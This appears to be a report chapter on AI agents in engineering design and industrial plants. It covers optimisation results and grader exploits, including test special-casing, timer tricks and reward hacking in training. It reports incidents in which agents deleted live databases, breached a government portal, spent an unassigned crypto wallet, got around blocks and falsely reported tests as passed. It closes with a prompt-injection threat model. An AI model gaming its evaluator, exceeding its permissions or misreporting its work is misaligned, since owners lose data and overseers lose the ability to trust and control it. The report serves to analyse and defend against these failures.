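To use AlphaEvolve, engineers mark the parts of a program that may change and write a function that scores the result. The harness gives the model a few earlier programs with their scores and prompts it for an edit. Ordinary code determines the order of these steps, so AlphaEvolve is closer to a workflow, although Google calls it an agent.

One of its first jobs was to reduce wasted capacity in data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if some of its processor cores are free. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that can run a new job and then ranks them by a score. AlphaEvolve searched for a better scoring formula and found this one:

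score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. In an invented example, a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
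|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 10 cores, 10 GB |
| *c* and *m* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Score | −3.00 | −5.25 |
| Free after the job | 2 cores, 8 GB | 8 cores, 2 GB |

Machine A is the better choice because on machine B, the job would leave eight cores with only 2 GB of memory to share, and few other jobs could use them.

AlphaEvolve chose the formula, and people set almost everything else, including the two inputs and the simulator that replayed past workloads. Borg also limits the choice to machines that can run the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine too small for it.

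The engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and installed it across all of Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the formula had been in production for over a year by May 2025. Only Google has measured the saving, but a measurement from working data centres is much better evidence than a simulator's score.

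In another project, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to split large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit Google's AI chips. The engineers collected matrix sizes from real users, used half in the search and kept the rest to test the finished rule. The multiplications ran 23% faster on average, but training a Gemini model took only 1% less time. These figures imply that the multiplications make up about a twentieth of the training time. Improving one component a lot may likewise barely improve the whole product.

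### AlphaEvolve's work on chips

Google also asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power used by an arithmetic circuit in its AI chip, the TPU, without changing the circuit's calculations. Engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a programming language for hardware. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

The rewrite went into an upcoming TPU, but it may have made no difference to the finished chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools, which later turn Verilog into logic gates, found the same improvement independently. They give no figure for the area or power saved.

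A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. Again, the benefit is not measured, so there is better evidence of wider use than of the size of the gains.

The same announcement gives more specific results for power grids and warehouse routing. AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find feasible solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, used it to improve routing by 10.4% over a method it had already optimised heavily, and expects to save more than 15,000 km of travel a year.

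Other companies can now run such searches themselves. AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google Cloud names the chipmaker Infineon among the companies that have experimented with it. A plant or design office would still have to supply the scoring function, which may be the hardest part.

### Operating professional design software

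AlphaEvolve works on programs that other software can run and score. In mechanical design, an agent may also have to operate the software that engineers use to draw and simulate parts. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in 26 professional packages for mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, circuit boards and 3D graphics. Of the seven models tested on 306 of these tasks, Claude Opus 5 did best, with 44.7 points out of 100.

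The design-optimisation tasks are closest to the propose-and-test loop. The agent has to improve one property, such as a part's mass, without breaking any constraints. It chooses the shape or layout, while people have already fixed the objective, the constraints and usually the software. After the run, a separate program opens the files and checks them. A design that breaks a constraint scores zero however light it is. For many tasks, the score of a valid design is

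(result − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the starting part weighs 10 kg and the reference design 8 kg, a valid part of 8.5 kg scores (8.5 − 10)/(8 − 10) = 0.75.

Of the 231 optimisation runs, 169 (73%) scored zero, 53 got partial credit and 9 got full credit. Most of the zeros came from designs that broke a constraint, so the agents seldom got as far as choosing among valid designs.

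The agents also often failed to notice their mistakes. Across all tasks, 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Opus 5's ended with the agent declaring the work complete. In one run, the agent cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong face of a part and reported that it had met every requirement. An agent can look at a picture of its part, but it can't confirm from the picture that a hole has exactly the right depth, so the harness would have to measure the part before accepting it.

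The way an agent operates the software makes a large difference to cost:

| | Score with typed commands | Cost per task | Score with screen and mouse | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.6 | $8.96 | 40.5 | $29.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.3 | $0.54 | 2.0 | $1.08 |

The two columns of scores cover different tasks, but all the models in a column were tested on the same tasks. A company whose design software accepts typed commands may therefore be able to use a much cheaper model.

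Agents succeeded in only 6 of 168 runs when the work passed through several software packages. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when another program imported it. Gao and colleagues also let the agents choose their own software and order of work for four of these tasks, and successes rose from 0 of 28 runs to 13 of 28. Part of that rise may come from easier grading, because the free-choice version checked only the final design, while the version with prescribed software and steps also checked the files passed between programs.

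The harness may also have held the agents back. It kept only the latest 15 turns of each run, while the prescribed multi-package tasks took 191 turns on average. The models date from the summer of 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. The checks are strict about geometry and simulated behaviour but don't include manufacturing the parts.

Agents have similar trouble with the physical layout of chips. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with design tools. Chip engineers spend a lot of time repairing layouts after the tools have run. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) provides 145 tasks of this kind, in which an agent must fix violations of manufacturing rules or reach targets for power, speed and area.

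### Why a design does worse on cases the agent hasn't seen

Newer models have attempted longer engineering jobs. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Five tasks concern physical engineering, and the others concern software, machine learning and scientific computing. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0% and an estimate of the best attainable solution scores 100%, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% at $105 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2% at $235 per attempt.

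These percentages are a poor guide to how agents do on ordinary engineering work, because the researchers rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. The more useful finding is the comparison between an agent's results on the cases it could test and on the hidden cases that determined its score.

In one task, the agent designs an electric aircraft, given a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It has up to eight hours to measure parts within a fixed budget, write its own physics models and make a few practice flights, but it can't run the simulator that determines its score. That simulator then tests the design on 34 flights with different missions, winds and manufacturing variations. Only one of the 112 attempts reached the estimated ceiling.

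On the 21 of 26 tasks where visible and hidden cases could be compared, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden ones. They also overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, so asking an agent how well its design will work doesn't solve the problem.

Still, an agent's own tests are useful for choosing between designs. Picking the best of eight attempts at each task with hindsight raised the strongest models' scores by 14 to 18 points, and choosing by the agent's own test results captured about half of that gain. An engineering firm can use those results to decide which designs to examine further, but the chosen design will probably do worse in use than in the agent's tests.

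### A laboratory campaign with 29,527 mixtures

In a laboratory, agents can test their proposals by running experiments. Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described in 2023, was an early example. Built on GPT-4, it searched for instructions, wrote code for laboratory robots and carried out two well-known types of reaction that join carbon atoms. This showed that a language model could run an experiment, but it was not an industrial search for a better product.

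In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger campaign at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI announced the results in February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. The campaign aimed to make a fluorescent test protein as cheaply as possible in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without using living cells.

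GPT-5 chose the amounts of the other ingredients. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, and most reactions ran for 20 hours. People set the objective, the plate layout and the controls, wrote the robots' procedures and loaded the materials. A program rejected designs that used unavailable ingredients or impossible volumes. Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds. Testing them one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years. Because the tests ran in large batches, however, GPT-5 could revise its approach only five times, between rounds.

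The program let through only two seriously flawed plates out of 480. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, which made the reactions too large. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well, so the plate produced no protein. These errors wasted some material and laboratory time.

The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method, a saving of 40%. The following breakdown comes from the published yields and costs:

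| | Published baseline | Best mixture from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cell extract and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Cell extract and DNA account for $328 of the $393 saved per litre. The laboratory put the same amounts of both into every reaction, so GPT-5 did not vary them from well to well. These amounts were lower than in the published method, which explains about 40% to 50% of the saving per gram, depending on whether the reduction is counted before or after the higher yield. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for finding mixtures that gave a good yield with less extract.

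The higher yield has several possible causes. After the third round, the scientists improved the cell extract and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the published method. Performance then jumped, but it's unclear which change was responsible. The scientists also didn't run a conventional optimisation program with the same number of tests for comparison, so nobody knows how much the language model added.

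The scientists confirmed the result outside the loop by retesting the leading mixtures in larger plates and, by hand, in 2 ml tubes. Retesting is necessary because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. Suppose 1,000 mixtures are equally good and repeated measurements of each vary by 17%, the typical figure for the campaign's plates after some early improvements. Averaging four repeats halves the error to 8.5%. The highest of the 1,000 averages will then be about 3.2 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 27% too high.

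The retests also revealed a problem with the evaluator. Of the six finalists, the mixture with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in both sizes of plate, probably because the reactions got less oxygen in the plates. A search guided by small plates can therefore miss the best mixture for a larger container, and the ranking might change again in an industrial tank. Smith and colleagues also tried one finalist on 12 other proteins and detected nine of them, so a manufacturer might need a new search for its own product.

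### Solar panels that float

Sometimes a candidate scores best only because the evaluator has a flaw. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) found this in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, when they used a language model to arrange solar panels on a flat roof. The model wrote programs that generated the arrangements, and a simulator calculated how much energy each would collect in a day.

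The first search found structures that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel. But some of the panels floated in the air, which let sunlight pass underneath to the panels below. The simulator had no rule against floating panels, so the researchers added a program that starts from the panels on the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. A structure now loses many points if it has panels that this program can't reach.

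The next search exposed a different flaw. To decide whether a panel is in shade, the simulator traces a line toward the sun and checks whether another panel blocks it. With slivers and gaps smaller than a millimetre, this numerical check missed the blocking panel, so the simulator could count the same sunlight several times for stacked panels. The researchers corrected this too and ran the search again.

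The valid designs were much less impressive. The best one collected 2.9% more energy than an open cube designed by people with the same panel area. Another used 40% less panel area than the cube and collected 88.8% as much energy. When the researchers allowed up to four times the cube's area, the search found a structure that collected slightly less than the best design it had found at the cube's area. That smaller design was still allowed, so the search had missed at least one better design.

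All these figures come from simulations of one summer day in Boston. Even the repaired simulator tests only whether the panels connect, not whether they would withstand wind, so a structure hanging by one corner could pass.

If the loop keeps whatever scores highest, it will keep a design that exploits a fault, even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives an example from the video game StarCraft II, in which agents in training learned to leave the area that their control software covered. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them.

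Some programs written by language models look more deliberate. In one task in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to speed up an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test data contained only positive numbers, which the operation leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and otherwise ran the calculation. The test recorded a speedup of 374 times.

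This kind of exploit is fairly common in programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The checks described in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 of the programs agents submitted, or 14.5%. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other programs altered the timer or did part of the work where the timer couldn't record it.

### How training can favour the grader

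Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, a propose-and-test loop in which a grader scores each attempt. Here, a flaw in the grader changes the model instead of a single design.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes this happening in a model trained to write faster programs for graphics processors. In the first version of its training, 82 of 250 programs used a timing loophole to appear faster than they were. The apparent average speedup was 18 times. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks that appeared in similar training, including programs that ran new code and then ignored its output.

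A model could learn each trick separately or learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart, because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do the job well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them.

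Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

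| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted, even when its leaders supposedly wanted the opposite. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training in 14 coding tests on topics such as programming style, though the amount varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the preferences changed much less.

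The researchers got a similar result with an openly available model, gpt-oss-120b, and a copy of it that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

The experiments used training versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released, and none of the tasks involved industrial design. They still give engineers a reason for caution, because an agent that has learned to satisfy graders, and can tell how a simulator will score its work, may pursue a high score even where that conflicts with what the engineer intended. Better models won't necessarily have this problem less often, since more reinforcement learning may strengthen the tendency.

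### Better tests and their limits

The easiest protection is to keep some test cases away from the agent, as Google did with half of its matrix sizes. This catches designs that fit only the visible cases, provided the hidden cases differ in a way that exposes the flaw. GPT-5.5's program would pass a hidden test with inputs of another size, because it did the proper calculation for those, but it would fail a test with inputs of the original size that included some negative numbers.

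Hidden cases don't help if the flaw is in the simulator. Testing on different dates would not have ruled out the floating solar panel, because the simulator allowed panels to float on every date. A second simulator, preferably one that other people wrote with different methods, has a better chance of catching such errors. For example, a different ray-tracing program might have caught the slivers that the first one missed. But two simulators can share an assumption. If both leave out wind, neither will show that a structure would collapse in a storm.

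Engineers can also repair each flaw as they find it. Brenner and colleagues had to do this repeatedly, because each time they closed one loophole, the search found another. This approach requires inspecting the winning designs, and those with unusually high scores are the obvious place to start. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* include a language model that reads the programs for signs of cheating, but nobody can tell from the number it catches how many it misses.

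Engineers can sometimes restrict what an agent may change so that most of its errors are harmless. In Google's matrix project, AlphaEvolve could change how the chip split a matrix multiplication into smaller parts but not the multiplication itself, so a bad proposal could only make it slower. Engineers can't easily restrict changes this way for an aircraft or a solar structure, because almost any change of shape affects whether the design works.

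Where that isn't possible, people may have to check the finished design. In another project, AlphaEvolve made an important AI calculation 32% faster. The system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final program was correct for all possible inputs. This kind of proof is practical for a short program but rarely for a whole machine.

A physical test avoids the simulator's errors, but it costs more and covers only the conditions that engineers try. The protein campaign still needed retests in tubes, even though every earlier score had come from a real experiment. For an expensive product, it makes sense to let the agent search with a cheap simulator, then check a few of the top designs with an independent simulator, and then build the best one.

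Withheld tests also become less informative if engineers give the agent the results after a design fails, because the agent can then revise the design to pass those cases. After ten such rounds, it may have fitted the design to the withheld cases almost as closely as to the visible ones. The engineers then need new cases, and they should keep at least one set to use only once, just before deciding whether to build.

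## What goes wrong when an agent can act?

Agents have deleted live databases, broken into a government server and reported successful tests of programs that didn't exist, all with no attacker involved. The cases described here come mostly from office software, websites and cloud computing, but an agent with access to plant equipment could fail in the same ways, and some of the damage would be harder to repair.

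### A clean-up that deleted the wrong system

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost an online course platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, 2026). He managed the platform's cloud resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them and records what exists in a state file. The trouble began because Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started building a second copy of everything.

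Grigorev stopped it and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old files across so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then proposed that Terraform delete everything listed in that file, saying this would be simpler than removing items one by one. Grigorev saw the proposal and let it go ahead because he thought the file listed only duplicates. The command removed the live database, the network and every backup he could see. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it 24 hours later.

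With the right state file, the same command would have been harmless. No one checked the items about to be deleted against those created that evening. The database also lacked deletion protection, a setting that blocks such commands until someone turns it off. Grigorev has since added it, along with separate backups and a daily test that one of them works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

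An agent can cause damage by misreading a single result. In July 2025, Google's coding agent reportedly deleted a product manager's files after misinterpreting a failed attempt to create a folder, according to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry. The harness could have checked that the folder existed before allowing the next step.

### Research that ended inside a government server

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then exploited a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. There it read some internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI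 found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal doesn't contain any.

The agent went beyond the task because it had far more access than the task required. A tool that could only fetch published pages would have been enough to find public figures, but the agent had a live internet connection and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

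Nobody noticed the breach in time, either. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. The government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another, in which an agent looking for public information changed an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators.

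These 19 cases don't show how often agents exceed their tasks. OpenAI warned against using its reports to estimate that, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

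### A deletion during a freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software by conversation. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies despite his freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry.

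The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction, because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Switching the agent to a read-only database account would have enforced the freeze. Giving it a separate copy of the database for development would have made a mistaken deletion much less serious.

The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion. This was wrong. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered databases. A user who believed the agent might have abandoned recoverable data, so recovery instructions should come from a source other than the agent that caused the problem.

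Asking for confirmation doesn't always prevent such mistakes. Prisma, which makes database software, describes how a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed to the live database. Error messages often name the option that skips a warning, Prisma explains, and an agent trying to finish its task may use that option where a person might hesitate. The harness needed to check which database the command would reach.

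### Tests that never ran

A user of Google's Antigravity coding tool filed a report, *Antigravity bug*, after the tool's agent announced "100% success" on a set of tests. One of the test files and a component the agent claimed to have built did not exist. The user concluded that the model had invented the test results. In the report's title, the user also blamed the tool for announcing success without saving any files, so the harness may be partly at fault. A completion check that looked for the files and ran the tests itself would have caught the problem in either case.

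Lemkin's agent reportedly also produced false test results and invented data. Having a second model check the work may not solve this. According to Forlini, on 6 October 2026 a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The harness's log of every command it runs is better evidence, provided the agent can't edit the log.

### What carries over to equipment

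None of these cases damaged machinery. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from its own tests and reports from AI companies, so a factory accident could easily be missing from the catalogue. The protein experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, where GPT-5's errors spoiled two laboratory plates, are closer to industrial work.

The following examples are invented, but they show how each kind of failure could cause physical damage:

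| Failure | Example in a plant | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the system | An old drawing shows a pipe as disused, so the agent closes its valve | The pump it supplied runs dry and ruins its seals |
| Exceeding the task | An agent asked to measure a compressor's efficiency changes its speed to get a clearer reading | Other machines get gas at the wrong pressure and spoil their product |
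| Irreversible step | The agent adds a catalyst to the wrong tank | The plant has to discard the batch |
| Reporting work not done | The agent closes a work order for lubrication that nobody carried out | A bearing wears out weeks later |

Grigorev could recover fully because a copy of a database is as good as the original. Damage to a compressor can't be undone this way. If an agent reduces the flow through certain compressors too far, the gas surges back and forth and can damage the bearings and seals. Restoring the previous setpoint may stop the surging, but it doesn't repair the damage. Even a shutdown that damages nothing can be expensive. The estimate for the Egyptian refinery was $35 million.

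Undoing a change can also be risky. Restoring yesterday's version of a program usually works, but the old setpoints for a tank may be wrong if its level and temperature have changed since.

Many plants, however, have protections that Grigorev and Lemkin lacked. Interlocks and safety instrumented systems can stop equipment whatever the agent does, and a mechanical relief valve works without software. Many processes also change slowly enough for an operator to step in, whereas a deletion can finish within minutes. But these protections respond to dangerous physical conditions, so they would not detect that a work order had been marked complete for a repair nobody made. False reports may therefore be the failure that carries over most directly to plants.

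### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

When several agents share a job, each can do its part correctly while none of them checks the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

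No program could do both. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, it had to treat at least 27 people, and even perfect choices would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. They ran most combinations about 30 times. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's:

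| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

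The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered harmful results and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. On the recommender, they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant.

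Even the 84% does not prove a cause, because the researchers assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours. The model that read the records also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgements, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation is still plausible. A coder that works only on its assigned module is following instructions, and an agent that rewrote others' work without permission would cause different problems.

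In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder, the safety lead, responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind on the recommender. Appointing a safety lead without the document raised the average sepsis score by 26 points but the recommender score by less than 2.

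Several more obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either, and neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the manager. A group chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.

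A safety lead can also make a team more cautious than intended. With Mythos Preview, teams with a lead caught 19 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the single agent did, but catching more cases generally meant treating more people at greater cost. A similar lead in a plant might stop production too readily. Without a lead, though, one agent could reduce a pump's flow to protect the pump while the agent responsible for the heat exchanger fed by that pump only reported that the exchanger was overheating.

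### Poor permissions or a willingness to break limits?

One explanation for these incidents is that engineers gave agents too much access and too few checks. Another is that training gave the models certain tendencies, such as continuing to pursue a goal after meeting a limit.

Grigorev's account supports the first explanation, and he blames himself. Amazon similarly blamed "user error" for an outage in December 2025, which happened after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). But Amazon has a commercial interest in that explanation. Nolan also cites reports that an internal document about a series of outages originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone later removed the reference.

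Permissions alone explain some of OpenAI's cases less convincingly. The agent that found the cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it was allowed to use the money, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another agent knew it was not supposed to access the web but used outside services to get around the block. Financiarul reports that the agent kept developing this method after finding another way to answer the question, and even after the task had ended.

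In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that graders in earlier training had rewarded cheating they didn't detect, and that this made the agents more likely to cheat later. The experiments with o3, in which the model increasingly sided with its grader as training went on, make his explanation more plausible but don't establish what caused the breach.

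It helps to ask whether correct information would have prevented an incident. Grigorev's agent would have deleted only the duplicates if it had used the right state file. The agent with the wallet already had information that it might not have permission, so more information probably wouldn't have stopped it. Better access controls might have prevented both incidents, so a permissions fix that works doesn't rule out a problem with the model.

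A cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how the two explanations can overlap. The instructions named the simulated networks that agents could attack, but live internet access gave the agents the opportunity to go beyond them. According to OpenAI, two of 19 events the institute identified involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Researchers would also need to know how many runs each model had to determine whether one was more likely to use that opportunity.

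Lists of incidents can't settle the question, because they select for particular kinds of failure. METR's list includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intentions, so it excludes honest mistakes like the one in Grigorev's account. In 25 of its 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. No agent in those 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring, but OpenAI has since reported cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

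*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. With these records, investigators could recreate an incident many times, changing only the model, the instructions or the permissions. If different models with the same access crossed a limit about equally often, poor permissions would be the better explanation. If one model crossed it much more often than the others, or kept looking for new routes after engineers closed the first, its dispositions would matter more.

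The experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. On the sepsis task, the choice of model explained 5% of the variance in safety scores, and how the researchers organised the agents explained another 16%. On the recommender, the choice of model explained 24% and the organisation of the agents 6%. The balance may therefore differ between kinds of incident. It would also depend on which models the researchers included, and all five in this experiment came from Anthropic.

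After the incidents, OpenAI strengthened its access controls, blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and improved its grading of the models' behaviour. If its agents cause fewer incidents in future, it may be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from tighter permissions and how much from better-behaved models.

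## How could an outsider misuse an industrial agent?

An outsider could plant misleading text in a document that the agent reads, tamper with one of its tools, or steal its credentials. In standard tests, the best models of 2026 resist nearly all planted text, but attackers who adapt and keep trying still succeed. Industrial plants therefore need to limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

### What an agent exposes

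An outsider who wants to reach a plant's equipment usually has to break into the office network and then cross into operational technology (OT). An agent can shorten that path because it reads supplier manuals, emails and technicians' notes, some of which outsiders write or can alter. It also holds credentials for the historian and the maintenance system. If it can also change setpoints, it connects the network where the emails arrive to the equipment. CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes among the risks of AI in OT.

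An outsider can misuse an agent by planting instructions in a document it reads, because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), current models don't reliably separate the instructions they should trust from the text they shouldn't. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no contact with the victim. An engineer's ordinary request to consult a manual can trigger the attack, and copies of one planted document can reach many agents.

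### Text, tools and credentials

In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that an agent treats as an instruction. The text can change which tool the agent picks, what values it supplies and how it interprets later results, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains. A maintenance agent might order the wrong part or dismiss a high vibration reading as normal. If the agent saves a false claim from a document to memory, the claim can affect later jobs even after someone deletes the document.

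In the simulated robot teams of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), an attack on one agent sometimes led its teammates to take harmful actions too. Giving each agent its own model call reduced this, but attacks could still spread through the agents' shared memory.

An attacker can also target the tools. The model chooses a tool by its description, so a false description can lead it to send data to the wrong place or to change something it only needed to read. An accurately described tool can still return false readings if someone has compromised its server. *SEAL* (2026) studies how attacks through poisoned tools can persist.

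Stealing the agent's credentials may be the simplest route, because the thief doesn't have to deceive a model. An outsider who has them can log in to the maintenance system directly and avoid every check in the harness, so the maintenance system itself has to limit what the account can do. If the account can edit every work order on the site, so can the thief, even if the harness only let the agent save drafts.

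### From a tampered service sheet to a wrong work order

In this invented case, an outsider takes over a supplier's email account and sends a plant a revised service sheet for its pumps. The outsider has changed the greasing interval from three months to 12 and added a note that the earlier figure was a misprint.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Mail software files the sheet with the plant's manuals | The plant accepts sheets only with the supplier's digital signature |
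| Search | The agent, planning next quarter's work, finds the new sheet | The search covers only documents that an engineer has approved |
| Reading | The model accepts the correction | The model flags the change as suspicious |
| Drafting | The agent drafts a work order that postpones greasing until next year | The maintenance system rejects longer intervals from the agent's account |
| Approval | A planner sees a tidy order that cites the supplier, and approves it | The approval screen shows the old and new intervals side by side |
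| Operation | Nobody greases the bearings | A vibration monitor raises an alarm, probably after some wear |

Only the safeguard at the reading stage depends on the model. The approval screen should take both intervals from the database, because the agent's summary may hide the problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it. Contestants managed this thousands of times.

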